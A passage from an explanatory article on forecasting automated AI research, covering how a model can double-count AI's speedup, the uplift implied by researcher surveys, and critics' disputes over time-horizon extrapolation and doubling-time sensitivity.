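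A single model can also count the same effect twice. Lifland and colleagues found and corrected a case of this in August. Their earlier code assumed that today's pace of progress was the pace people would achieve without AI. Suppose time horizons double every 4 months and AI already makes progress 1.25 times as fast. A model that uses 4 months as the human-only rate and then adds AI's help predicts a doubling every 3.2 months, even though the 4 months already reflects that help. Forecasters can easily make the same mistake when they extrapolate a recent trend by hand and then move the forecast date earlier because AI is accelerating research.

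One safeguard is to keep some evidence out of the calibration and use it to test the model. For example, a modeller could set the starting value from trials and code output, then check whether the model predicts the recent rise in capability scores. The filter ruled out that test, because a model fitted to METR's estimate will match it whether or not the model is right.

### What critics dispute

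Tadepalli at first largely agreed with METR's findings, but later argued that the labor uplift needed to explain them is implausible. One of his earlier calculations used a serial uplift of 7. By Greenblatt's formula, a company with that uplift should prefer losing 91% of its experimental compute to losing its AI models. It should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing the models, if quadrupling the number of researchers achieves as much as doubling their speed. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

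OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. By Tadepalli's reading, the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Both answers imply a serial uplift of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

These answers are probably better than estimates of a multiplier, because people are comparing AI with something whose value they know. But the comparison is with GPT-5.2, not with having no AI, so the total uplift must be higher. If GPT-5.2 already gave an uplift of 1.4 (an invented figure), the total would be about 1.8, a little below what METR's central estimate requires if experimental compute explains much of the acceleration. The survey also covers a different company. Its results make an uplift of 7 harder to believe, but they don't rule out 2 or 3.

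Naam instead criticizes the time-horizon method. The task lengths that OpenAI reports from its own work were far below benchmark horizons, and between June and October they grew much more slowly than extrapolated benchmarks or *AI 2027* would predict. A constant gap would be relatively easy to correct for. If the horizon is 33 times too long, it is about five doublings too high, which adds 20 months to the forecast at four months per doubling. A widening gap is more serious because it means the doubling time is wrong too. Four months of data from one company can't establish that the gap is widening, but they are a good reason to ask for a longer series.

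Another of Tadepalli's objections concerns what happens after research is automated. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. People who expect this to take longer often argue that AI will lack data from fields outside AI research, however good it becomes at improving itself. METR's assessment is not evidence for or against that argument. A better starting value can improve the forecast of when research will be automated, but the time from then to expert-level AI in every field depends on other parts of the model.

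Mowshowitz accepts that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had deliberately slowed development. He also warns that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly shift the forecast date. In the simple August formula, lengthening the doubling time from 5 months to 6 delays the Automated Coder by about four months if today's speedup is 2, and by nearly seven if it is 1.2.
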